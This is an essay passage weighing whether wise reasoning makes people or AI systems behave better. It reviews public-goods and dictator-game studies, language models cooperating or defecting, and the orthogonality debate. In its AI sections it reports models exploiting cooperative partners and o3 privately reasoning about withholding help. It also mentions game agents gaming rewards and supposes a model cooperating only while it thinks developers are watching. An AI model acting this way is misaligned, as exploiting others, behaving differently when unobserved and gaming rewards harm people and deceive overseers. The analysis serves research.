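More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether they were right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *TastyBench* instead used an outcome, asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Models were bad at this too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

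The researchers didn't agree much with each other either. Their preferences matched those of colleagues in the other pair 53 per cent of the time before discussion and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only among strongly confident preferences, from 59 to 68 per cent. The 77 per cent figure therefore describes the comparisons on which experts found it easiest to agree. A model would have had little to learn from their preferences on most of the others.

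In mathematics, a model can also make many attempts. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof checker can pick it out. A model could write 500 research proposals just as easily, but without good judgment it couldn't tell which one to keep. So a model can succeed in mathematics without being right very often, while a test like *TASTE* counts every mistake.

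### Whether models have the wrong design

Johnson and colleagues raise the possibility that training could never bring current models up to the human standard of metacognition, just as a squirrel could never learn to speak by listening to people. A language model produces text one piece at a time, using what it has read and written so far. Within each step, information passes only from earlier layers of the model to later ones. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that models can plan to some extent, such as by choosing a rhyme in advance, but argue that metacognition requires a system to reflect on its thoughts and devise strategies for regulating them.

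A model can get round part of this limitation by writing down its reasoning and reading it back. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out, suggest that this helps a great deal. The best of the early models scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, according to R&D World. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

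Astra achieved that score with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. This fits Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that training may not be enough without changes to how a model works. But the score makes their comparison with the squirrel look too pessimistic, at least for exploring a new situation and changing plans.

Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wanted. If he is right, the ability to plan has improved much faster than the ability to judge what is worth doing. The games don't test that judgment, because a player who finishes a level has clearly done what the game required. The nurse, by contrast, could follow a chatbot's advice exactly and still not know whether it was good.

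## Whether wiser reasoners behave better toward others

Nobody can score a chatbot's advice to the nurse directly, so it would help to know that wise advisers tend to care about the people affected. Johnson and colleagues base their hope that wise machines will favor the common good on evidence about people, but the only evidence their May 2025 draft cites is a 2017 paper about how strangers share small sums of money.

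The claim that wiser reasoners behave better toward others matters for neutrality as well as for safety. If practising the skills makes people more generous by changing what they want, the skills are not neutral in effect. But wise people may be more generous only because they see more clearly how to get what they already wanted. In that case the skills could leave people's aims unchanged, and might help a selfish person pursue selfish aims more effectively.

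### Four strangers and a shared pot

In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) had online workers play a public goods game. Each of four anonymous players received 40 cents and chose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among all four, regardless of what each had contributed. The table shows how many cents a player ends up with.

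| Player's choice | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Give all 40 cents | 80 | 20 |
| Keep all 40 cents | 100 | 40 |

A player gets back only half of what he puts in, so giving everything costs him 20 cents whatever the others do. Yet all four players earn more if everyone gives everything than if no one gives anything.

Some earlier experiments found that people give less when they think for longer. Grossmann and colleagues suspected that this effect depends on how people think. In their first experiment, 634 people played the game and filled in the wise-reasoning questionnaire about a conflict with a close friend. The researchers told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to think for at least ten. A control group with no time instruction decided about as fast as the hurried group, so the main analysis combined the two.

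Among people whose wisdom scores were one standard deviation below average, those who had to wait gave less than the rest, a result just short of statistical significance (p = .051). Among people one standard deviation above average, those who had to wait gave more, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .177). The two effects differed significantly from each other (p = .019), although the result fell just short of significance when the researchers kept all three groups separate (p = .055). So there is some evidence that a delay affects high and low scorers differently, but not that thinking for longer makes wise people more generous.

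High scorers gave more in the group that had to wait (p = .002), but the score had no clear relation to giving in the other two groups. Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that wise reasoners seem "no more prosocial" than others when they decide spontaneously. If wise reasoners simply cared more about strangers, one might expect them to give more even without a ten-second wait.

In the control group, where players chose their own pace, Grossmann and colleagues found that high scorers who played more slowly also gave less, but the decline was less than half as steep as among low scorers.

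The other two experiments tried to induce wiser thinking instead of measuring it. In one, 547 people considered the game in either the first or the third person, much as the diarists did. In the other, 464 people saw a banner on every page reading either "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". Slower players gave less than faster ones if they were thinking in the first person or saw the "here and now" banner. Among those thinking in the third person or shown the "bird's-eye view" banner, this difference was small and not significant.

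But these players chose how long to take, so the slow ones may have differed from the fast ones in other ways. When the researchers imposed a ten-second wait in the banner experiment, the wait had no significant direct effect on giving, and its effect did not differ significantly by banner.

### When a selfish player would give

Even a selfish person may cooperate with people he will meet again, and a repeated version of the game shows how likely another meeting has to be. Suppose four households share a private lane. Every winter, each can put £40 toward repairs, which are worth twice what they cost and benefit all four equally, so the sums are the same as in the game. Suppose also that everyone pays until somebody doesn't, and then nobody pays again.

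A household that cares only about its own money can skip its payment and be £20 better off this winter. In every later winter it will then have £40 instead of £80. Let δ be the chance, after each winter, that there will be another one with the same neighbours. The expected number of later winters is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Paying is therefore at least as good as skipping when

40δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 1/3.

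The household breaks even at a chance of one in three and gains by paying at any higher chance. If the neighbours would start paying again after one winter without repairs, skipping costs £40 only once, and the break-even chance rises to one half. The household should keep its money in its last winter before moving away, whatever the neighbours do.

This household needs foresight and some understanding of its neighbours, which wise reasoning might well provide, but it doesn't need to care about those neighbours. Judged only by its payments, it would seem public-spirited until the year it moved.

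Foresight of this kind cannot fully explain the 2017 results, because the instructions told players that the interaction would end after a single decision, and in such a game a selfish player never gains by giving. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation either. In the first experiment, players who correctly identified which contributions paid best for the group and for the individual gave more than those who didn't. Still, people usually meet again in ordinary life, and they may bring habits from it into the laboratory. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that someone who steps back may see the game as one of many similar dilemmas.

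In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say and no way to respond, so even this reason for giving is absent. Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest*, had 774 people play it across three experiments while thinking in either the first or the third person. The paper opens with the basketball player LeBron James, who said he left his home-state team because he wanted to do "what's best for LeBron James".

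Their participants behaved in much the same way. Those who thought in the third person kept an average of $7.30 out of $10, compared with $6.78 for those who used the first person. The difference was small (0.20 standard deviations), and one of the experiments found almost none. Each experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, so Gainsburg and colleagues recommend relying on the combined result. Ethan Kross, one of those colleagues, had also worked with Grossmann on Solomon's paradox, where a very similar instruction raised wisdom scores.

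Gainsburg and colleagues suggest that distance makes people better at pursuing their own interests, so they cooperate when doing so can earn them more and keep the money when it can't. But giving doesn't earn people more in a single round of the public goods game either.

The results fit together better if distance helps people act on a moderate concern for others that they already have. A player who puts 40 cents into the pot loses 20, and the other three gain 60 between them, so she should give if she values a stranger's cent at more than a third of her own. In the dictator game, each dollar she gives up brings the stranger only one dollar, so she should give only if she values a stranger's dollar at least as much as her own. Someone who values it at half her own would give everything in the first game and nothing in the second, even though her aims are the same in both.

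Stepping back also seems to have changed what people thought about, which complicates the findings. In the third dictator experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts, and those using the third person mentioned moral principles less. That difference statistically accounted for about 37 per cent of the difference in how much they kept. In the 2017 banner experiment, by contrast, people who deliberated from the bird's-eye view mentioned moral concerns more than those who deliberated from the "here and now". If distance changes people's moral thinking, it doesn't always do so in the same direction.

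### Warmth toward the other side

Players in these games had no reason to dislike each other. In *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) instead studied people on opposite sides of real conflicts. They ran five correlational studies to see whether wisdom scores and attitudes go together, and two experiments to test whether changing how people reason changes their attitudes.

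In the correlational studies, people considered a conflict involving a group they identified with, rated their own reasoning and reported their feelings toward one or both sides. The conflicts included the 2014 protests in Hong Kong and the disputes over the 2015 US Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage. People who reported wiser reasoning felt warmer toward the other side. Across the four studies that compared distinct groups, the correlation was .21, so wisdom scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in warmth.

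At a Canadian university, Christian heterosexual students who scored higher on wise reasoning felt warmer toward gay people, and lesbian, gay and bisexual students who scored higher felt warmer toward Christians. Results from a separate perspective-taking questionnaire were less consistent, since lesbian, gay and bisexual students with higher scores felt warmer only toward their own group.

It is hard to tell what caused what. Someone who already likes the other side will find it easier to consider its views. Each participant also supplied both sets of ratings. Someone who cares about both sides of a quarrel has a good reason to find out what each wants, and Brienza and colleagues cite research in which moral motives strengthened wise reasoning. That effect would produce the same correlation.

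Warmer feelings toward another group are not always better. One of the studies took place after a Black man's death in police custody in Baltimore. Among people who identified strongly with the protesters, those who reported wiser reasoning trusted the police more. Whether they were right to do so depends on what the police had done. Brienza and colleagues themselves ask whether it is sometimes wise to feel negatively about another group.

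Their first experiment, the more relevant one for conduct, involved 776 white citizens of Britain and the United States. A randomly chosen group read a news article and answered four questions about it, such as what was uncertain and how people could work toward "arrangements that make all parties happy". These participants then reported wiser reasoning than the control group and showed a smaller gap between their warmth toward fellow citizens and toward immigrants (p = .030).

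Participants could then donate any part of a 50-cent or 50-pence bonus to a charity for new immigrants, or leave an email address to hear about volunteering for one. The exercise had no robust overall effect on either. If anything, people who had done it were slightly less likely to leave an address.

Brienza and colleagues did find an indirect effect on donations. The exercise narrowed the gap in warmth, and people with a narrower gap donated more, so the researchers' statistical model included some giving as an indirect effect of the exercise. But they randomly assigned only the exercise, not the size of the gap, and people who feel warmly toward immigrants may be generous for other reasons. Such an indirect effect can appear even if the exercise doesn't increase the group's donations.

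The second experiment, on 791 white Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, measured attitudes toward Chinese and Asian people. Participants who did a similar exercise rated these groups at 66.5 on a 100-point scale of warmth, compared with 62.9 for the other participants (p = .011). The exercise did not significantly narrow the gap between participants' feelings toward these groups and toward their own group (p = .165).

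Both exercises also included a question about outcomes that would be good for everybody. A person who spends a minute looking for "arrangements that protect and benefit all people" is practising an aim as well as a way of thinking. So even if the exercise had clearly raised donations, the cause might have been that aim rather than the neutral parts of wise reasoning.

### A hundred euros to keep or give away

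The largest study of wisdom and giving is *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* by Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 13,500 people in nine European countries and asked each to divide €100 between a voucher for themselves and a donation to atmosfair, a non-profit that funds climate projects. The donations were for a project that supplied small electricity networks to villages without power. The choices were real because the researchers carried out a random 1 per cent of them, but this meant that each euro donated cost a participant only one cent on average.

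Participants rated ten statements about their reasoning in a recent personal conflict, fifteen statements about their thoughts while deciding on the donation, or both. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure donated 0.078 standard deviations more, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the second donated 0.128 standard deviations more.

These relationships are weak. Scores on the first and second measures accounted for 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of the variation in donations that age, gender, education, income and the other variables left unexplained. If you picked two participants at random, the one with the higher wisdom score would have donated more roughly 52 per cent of the time using the first measure and 54 per cent using the second. Age, gender, education and income together predicted donations no better than this. Donations rose with scores on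 the second measure mainly among people with low scores, and differed little among those with higher scores.

The second measure may overestimate the link, because participants rated their thoughts after choosing. Someone who has just given away €60 may remember thinking about other people more than she did.

Andor and colleagues also found that higher scorers reported more volunteering, more blood donation and better compliance with COVID-19 rules, among other things, with broadly similar results in all nine countries. Although the survey's anonymity reduces the temptation to lie, people who like to think well of themselves could overstate both how carefully they considered a neighbour's point of view and how carefully they followed the rules.

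Before deciding whether to donate, some participants read a statement inviting them to take an observer's point of view. They reported wiser reasoning about the decision than people who read no such statement (p = .013), but they did not donate more. People who took the position of someone benefiting from the project gave slightly more than those who took the observer's position. Andor and colleagues conclude that the link between wise reasoning and giving comes mainly from lasting differences between people, and they question whether brief prompts can make anyone more generous.

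As in the experiment on immigration, a short intervention raised wisdom scores without raising donations. Perhaps both interventions were too brief to change more than people's questionnaire answers. It is also possible that wise reasoning does not cause generosity, and that something else, such as an upbringing that encouraged both, makes people score well and give more.

### Why wise people might give more

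Foresight can't explain why higher scorers gave more to atmosfair, because nobody in a distant village will punish a participant for keeping the voucher, and the participant will never meet the other donors. Andor and colleagues suggest that reciprocity matters in some settings, but that wisdom may also help people appreciate the wider benefits of a donation or make them more motivated to live up to their values. They write that wisdom is "not a form of altruism" and that they wouldn't necessarily expect wise people to give more in a dictator game without any context.

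The idea that wise reasoning brings existing moral aims to mind fits more of the evidence. It would explain why high scorers in the public goods game gave more only when they had to wait, since people need time to remember what they care about. It would also fit the experiments on Solomon's paradox. In the banner experiment, people who cited moral concerns such as fairness as reasons for their decision gave more, as did those who used words like "we". But they listed these reasons after deciding, so some may have been justifications.

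If this explanation is right, wise reasoning could improve conduct without changing what people value. A man who values fairness but is rushed and anxious about money might give nothing, but give half if he stopped to think about the sort of person he wants to be. But someone who thinks charity makes people lazy might stop to think, remember his principles, and keep a coin he was about to drop into a collecting tin out of embarrassment.

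Part of the link may also come from the questionnaire's items about compromise. People who agree strongly with "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" are already reporting cooperative behaviour, so it would not be surprising if they also cooperated in a game.

The compromise items do not seem to account for the whole relationship. In the group that had to wait, they correlated with giving at .19, but so did items about taking an outsider's view, and items about change and multiple outcomes correlated at .18. Andor and colleagues likewise found that all five parts of wise reasoning were positively related to prosocial behaviour, to a largely similar degree. A statement such as "Thought the situation could unfold in many different ways" has no obvious moral aim, so something besides the wording must connect it to giving.

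Intellectual humility had the weakest correlation in the 2017 group (.10, not significant). The group had only about 200 people, so the differences between these correlations could be due to chance. But humility is also the easiest part of wise reasoning to define without mentioning anyone's interests, so it would be useful to know whether it really does the least to increase generosity.

These findings don't rule out that practice can change what people want. The best hint that it can is still the warmer feelings people reported after the month-long diary experiment. A better test would measure people's giving before and after months of training, in situations where giving could not benefit the giver. The three studies of conduct instead compared people who already differed, or tried to change people's thinking in a few minutes.

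### From people to machines

Even a strong link between wise reasoning and better treatment of others in people would be a weak basis for predictions about AI. The participants in these studies grew up in families and communities, and most of them presumably already felt sympathy and guilt and disliked looking mean. If wise reasoning makes them more generous by reminding them of these motives, its effect on a machine depends on whether the machine has any such motives.

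Researchers can at least have language models play the same games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player game in which contributions were doubled, as in the 2017 experiments. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent after 15 steps of reasoning. Having it reconsider its first decision also cut cooperation by more than half. OpenAI's o1, an early model designed to reason before answering, contributed in 20 per cent of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 per cent of trials without extended reasoning and 93 per cent with it.

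The reasoning models were not simply being shrewd, since they did poorly when they played together. Four copies of o1, playing for ten rounds with a warning that future interactions were uncertain, earned 740 points on average, while four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

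These models are now old, and even at the time, more reasoning did not always reduce giving. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated game in which players could pay to reward or punish each other. OpenAI's reasoning models generally contributed less than ordinary models. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens out of 20 at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest, although results at the highest setting varied widely.

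*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that frontier models play competitive games in similar ways but differ up to 48-fold in how much they cooperate. Four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while two of OpenAI's newest small models did so 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of comparable one-round dilemmas. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

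This is roughly what one would expect from Soares's argument about convergence. Training at different companies produced very similar strategic skill but different levels of willingness to share.

Cooperation rates depend on the set-up. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time in a standard one-round prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar temptation to be selfish. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that no model cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20 to 50 per cent, because each either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated. Most people are partly selfish and partly generous, so a relationship that psychologists find among them may not hold among models that behave like this.

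Models can also be selfish when they gain nothing from it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which a model loses nothing by helping other agents. It reports clear reasoning about withholding help in 39.3 per cent of o3's private thoughts, and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

Understanding a shared problem was not enough to solve it either. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), several models answered questions about a shared resource almost perfectly and still used it up sooner than other models did. In *Social Priors* (2026), a more direct test of motives, researchers trained models to be prosocial or antisocial and had them fish from a shared lake. Replacing one member of a stable group of five with an antisocial model was enough to break cooperation. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full twelve months.

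Good motives had limits too, since even groups made up entirely of the prosocial models lasted the full year in only 6 of 15 runs. More of the foresight that wise reasoning is supposed to bring might have helped them. That is a reason to want machines to be wise, even if wisdom does not make them kind.

These experiments mostly concern reasoning in general, but Grossmann and colleagues argued in 2017 that the kind of reasoning matters. A model trained to look for other viewpoints and doubt its first answer might cooperate more than one that only calculates its payoffs. Developers would still need to find out why it cooperated. They could tell it that a game had reached its last round and that nobody would learn what it chose. A model that had cooperated only because it expected to benefit later should then keep its money, unless it suspected that the developers were watching.

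## Whether the thinking skills can be separated from moral aims

A model that shares its money until the last round and then keeps it has learned a good deal about the other players without coming to care about them. A person could be like that too. Suppose a man called Victor sells shares in a solar farm that doesn't exist. Of the people he gives a 90 per cent chance of paying, about 90 per cent pay. He asks people what they want instead of guessing, so he knows that Mrs Hale, a retired teacher, hopes to leave something to her grandchildren and would be too ashamed to tell her son if she lost the money. He talks differently to a former accountant. When his two accomplices quarrel over how to divide their takings, he finds a split both can accept.

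On one view, Victor isn't puzzling, because the thinking skills can serve any goals. On another, the skills can't function properly without moral aims, so something must be wrong with his. On a third, Victor can have the skills without moral aims but may not stay that way, because someone who has learned to doubt his own beliefs and consider other viewpoints can do the same with his goals, and may change them.

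### A tool for any ends

The best-known version of the idea that intelligence is an all-purpose tool is the orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. There are a few exceptions, such as that a very unintelligent agent could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

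Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think a fully rational person must also have sensible goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly to satisfy it.

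The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them.

Johnson and colleagues hoped that wise machines would favour the common good. Chris Leong, commenting on this hope, accepted the orthogonality thesis and saw no reason why it wouldn't also apply to wisdom. Leong gave no further argument, and allowed that bringing out whatever makes a model wiser might also improve its alignment.

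Extending the orthogonality thesis from intelligence to wisdom needs an argument, because "wisdom" carries more moral meaning than "intelligence" does. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a later defence of the thesis, suggests that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word. Calling someone efficient does not imply that their aims are good.

For most of the skills, though, Leong's extension adds little to the original thesis. Bostrom's definition already covers calibration, imagining how events could unfold, knowing whom to ask and noticing that a case differs from the last one, because these are all ways of predicting and planning better.

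Humility fits the same pattern, although Bostrom lists it among the values that a superintelligence could lack. He means humility that an agent values for its own sake, whereas Victor has a practical reason to doubt himself. Suppose a sale brings him £20,000, and each person who doesn't pay calls the police, which costs him the equivalent of £80,000. By the rule the pharmacist used to decide when to answer, he should approach someone only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that they will pay. If he is 90 per cent sure and that figure is accurate, he gains an average of £10,000 per approach. An overconfident rival who is 90 per cent sure when the real figure is 70 per cent loses an average of £10,000.

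Viewpoint balancing is harder to separate from moral aims. Victor fully recognises Mrs Hale's interests but gives them no weight. If the skill allows any weights, he balances viewpoints as skilfully as anyone. If it requires giving some weight to everybody affected, he lacks it by definition, and the orthogonality thesis can't be extended to it because the skill already includes a goal.

We also can't infer much about which agents are common from a thesis about which are possible. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, most agents who acquired one ability would acquire the other, and people like Victor would be rare. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. But Dung mentions psychopaths as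 possible real-life "amoralists", people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. Psychopaths can't easily support both arguments, since one relies on their thinking badly and the other on their understanding morality well.

Dung's own evidence is that developers can use reinforcement learning to make an AI system excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some video-game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they couldn't, broad ability would place some limits on an agent's goals.

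The orthogonality thesis supports neutrality in definition for every skill except, perhaps, viewpoint balancing. It supports only a weak form of neutrality in use, because a skill can be compatible with any ends without serving them all equally well. Bostrom notes, for example, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge, and that some agents may want to remain ignorant of certain facts. The thesis also doesn't imply that acquiring a skill leaves an agent's goals unchanged, so it doesn't support neutrality in effect.

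### Whether the skills need moral aims

The case against separating the skills from moral aims comes mainly from Kristjánsson and colleagues. They call perspectival metacognition, as the common wisdom model describes it, "inert, unmotivated, and unmotivating", because someone can know how other people see a matter without knowing the right way to see it or being moved to act.

The model's moral aspirations could provide the missing motive, but Kristjánsson and colleagues find that they have almost no content. "Balancing interests", for example, could mean acting justly, looking after one's own group, respecting legal rights or trading favours. A manager would divide up bonuses differently under each interpretation.

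They prefer *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which has four functions in their model. A person with phronesis notices what matters morally in a situation and sees that it calls for a response. She decides what to do when virtues conflict, as when an honest answer would be unkind. She has a "blueprint", a general understanding of what makes a life go well. And she brings her emotions into line with her judgment, for instance by asking herself why a harmless remark has made her so angry. Metacognition plays a part in the last three functions, so it is not a separate component that could be used for other purposes. The motive to act comes partly from the blueprint and partly from the feelings that go with particular virtues, such as a just person's desire for people to get what they deserve.

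Victor's case is a problem for the argument that the skills are inert without moral aims. The skills need some motive, but it can be greed, and Victor is greedy enough to get up at six every morning to telephone pensioners. Kristjánsson and colleagues could reply that he has only what Aristotle called cleverness. They may be right that he lacks *phronesis*, but his skills still work.

A better argument starts from Victor's failure to see Mrs Hale's loneliness as a reason to leave her alone, even though he notices it, perhaps before her son does. Kristjánsson and colleagues are moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts. If they are right, Victor misses a fact, just as a smuggler does when he misreads the tide table. The smuggler finds out when his boat runs aground, but Victor could go on missing his fact for forty years without suffering for it. Even moral realism therefore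 gives little reason to expect that experience would correct him.

Kristjánsson and colleagues have some evidence that their four functions belong together. In a pilot study, measures of the functions were related as they had predicted, and the combined score was also related to a separate measure of prosocial behaviour. They recognise that explanations of morally motivated action risk being circular if the measure of *phronesis* used to explain it already includes moral motivation. They therefore recommend comparing the scores with what people do, whatever their motives.

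The blueprint is especially hard to measure. Villacís and Vaccarezza (2025), in *Promoting human development through virtue*, call it the model's most complex component and admit that it is controversial. Its developers measure it by moral identity, which is roughly how far people see being moral as part of who they are, and Villacís and Vaccarezza discuss the limitations of this approach. Victor could easily guess the best answers to a questionnaire about moral identity.

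Glück argues that people also need certain emotional abilities before they can use the skills when it matters. Her example is a conflict with her teenage daughter. To learn from it, she would have to ask how she had made the argument worse, and whether her dreams for her daughter had distorted how she saw her. The answers might threaten her belief that she is a good mother, and it would be easier to blame puberty.

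Glück and Nic Weststrate call the painful sort of thinking "exploratory reflection". They contrast it with "redemptive reflection", in which a person turns a bad experience into a story with a happy ending. In their data, exploratory reflection correlated with wisdom, while redemptive reflection correlated with well-being. Their later model includes an exploratory orientation, emotion regulation and concern for others among the components of wise behaviour.

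Of these three, only concern for others is clearly a moral aim. Victor, as a swindler, needs to control his emotions more than most people do, because he would lose the sale if he lost his temper. He also needs to face unwelcome facts about his scheme.

A fraudster may be worse at facing unwelcome facts about himself. If he likes to think of himself as decent, he has a reason to believe that his clients are greedy and can afford the loss, and that belief could lead him to misjudge them. A fraudster who didn't care about being decent could accept the same facts more easily. So a half-held moral aim might make a fraudster's thinking worse, whereas we would expect nearly the opposite if the skills needed moral aims to work.

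Grossmann and colleagues replied to Glück and their other critics in the same year. In their abstract, they promise to clarify what morality means for wisdom and to say more about how the moral and metacognitive components are related. Kristjánsson and colleagues were not satisfied with the reply. They say Grossmann and colleagues preferred virtue ethics, which bases morality on good character, to theories based on rules or consequences, but otherwise referred back to the aspirations they had already listed. Grossmann acknowledged elsewhere that the model's moral grounding "remains underspecified".

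The reply about emotion was that emotion regulation is already part of perspectival metacognition, and that empathy is more or less the same as perspective-taking. Victor has empathy if the word only means understanding how Mrs Hale will feel when the money is gone. He lacks it if the word also means feeling sorry for her, but in that case one of the thinking skills includes a moral aim. The aspiration to pursue the truth is ambiguous in a similar way, because Victor is very keen to know the truth himself but also to keep it from his clients.

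Lees and Young point out that in some parts of the 2020 paper moral aspirations drive people to use the skills, while in others people need the skills before they can act on moral aspirations, or even have them. Victor would seldom use his skills if moral aspirations were the only motive for using them, but self-interest seems to work too. The recruiters who thought about what a job candidate was thinking earned more points for themselves, without having been asked to act morally.

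One view is that the thinking skills depend on moral aims, so neither their definition nor their use is value-neutral. This is persuasive for balancing viewpoints and for seeing another person's trouble as a reason to help. For calibration, or for finding out what somebody wants, it shows that a person needs a motive, but not that the motive must be moral.

### Turning the skills on one's own goals

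Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They think general intelligence of the human kind is different because it includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop.

Perspectival metacognition seems closer to this general kind of intelligence. Victor asks himself every morning what he might be missing about the day's calls, and that habit might one day lead him to ask what he is missing about his life.

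Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to change it. An agent that ultimately wants only paper clips would judge a new goal by how many paper clips it led to. Similarly, suppose Victor ultimately wants only money, and he makes £200,000 a year from fraud but could make £40,000 from honest sales. Coming to prefer honesty would cost him £160,000 a year, and money is the only standard he has for judging the change. For this reason, Bostrom expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals.

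Knowing what is right might not make an agent good either, though one argument suggests it would. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If they are right, and there are also moral facts that an intelligent agent could discover, it seems to follow that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be good. Dung attributes this argument to Olle Häggström and notes that its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

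But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Suppose Victor gave excellent evening lectures on the ethics of trust and went on telephoning pensioners by day. An internalist would conclude that he didn't mean what he said in the lectures, but Mrs Hale would still lose her savings.

Still, people change their goals after thinking about them. Reflective equilibrium, which Johnson and colleagues hope will guide humans and machines, is one account of how this happens. In this process, when a person's principles conflict with her judgments about particular cases, she revises whichever she is less sure of.

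Suppose Victor, a swindler, believes that anyone careless enough to give money to a stranger deserves to lose it. Then another swindler takes his mother's savings, and Victor is certain that she didn't deserve it. He is surer of this than of his principle, so he makes an exception for people who are old and trusting. But most of his own victims are old and trusting too. He must now either give up swindling or find some relevant difference between them and his mother.

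He could easily find one: she is his mother. The principle that a man should protect his family and may cheat everyone else fits all the judgments he has made so far. To have a reason to reject it, he would need a judgment that doesn't fit it, such as a feeling that it was wrong to take Mrs Hale's money. Perspective-taking can show him how much Mrs Hale resembles his mother, but not that the resemblance matters. A fraudster who made no moral judgments at all would have none to adjust.

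Even when reflection leads Victor to give up fraud, his final goals may not have changed. Perhaps he wanted money only because he thought it would impress his estranged daughter. He asks her, learns that she is ashamed of it, and finds an honest job. He has only corrected a mistaken sub-goal, though the change looks like a moral conversion. If she had liked the money, he would have continued the fraud. To make the correction, he needed only a further goal and a willingness to check whether his plan served it. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to make corrections like this routinely.

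In other cases the goal itself is unclear. Victor may always have wanted to "be somebody" without working out whether that meant being rich or being respected. Doubting his first answer and asking how his life looks to other people could help him decide. This requires a vague goal, or several that conflict, and some wish to sort them out, which many people probably have. Bostrom thinks people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and that some may change their goals to make them more consistent. But two people who began with the same vague goal could settle it differently, and no later event would show that either had made a mistake.

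Replacing a clear final goal is much harder. If Victor wants money for its own sake, he needs some other motive to change that goal. Bostrom gives several examples. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It may benefit from showing others that it has changed, because they will make deals only with an agent that values keeping its word. Or it may want to satisfy other people's preferences about what its goals should be.

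Final goals can also change without reasoning. Bostrom notes that people can come to value a child for its own sake once they are parents. Victor might grow fond of Mrs Hale after thirty telephone calls. His habit of asking about her life would have given him the opportunity, but he would also have to be capable of such fondness.

Kristjánsson and colleagues describe a more orderly change. They use Aristotle to argue against Hume, who thought that reason has no part in choosing ultimate ends. A boy may share his sweets because his parents praise him for it. As an adult, he may come to understand why sharing is good and choose it for that reason. They regard this as a new desire, since reasoning has changed what he wants. But the change depends on a habit that his parents started, and Victor's parents may not have started one in him.

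In *The moral purpose of higher education*, Lapsley (2025) also seems to think that people need more than metacognitive skills to evaluate their aims. He says universities should help students develop a conception of the good life based on ethical frameworks, which motivate them to evaluate their aspirations and choices. A separate task is to teach the metacognitive side of wisdom, so that students can cope with conflict and misfortune.

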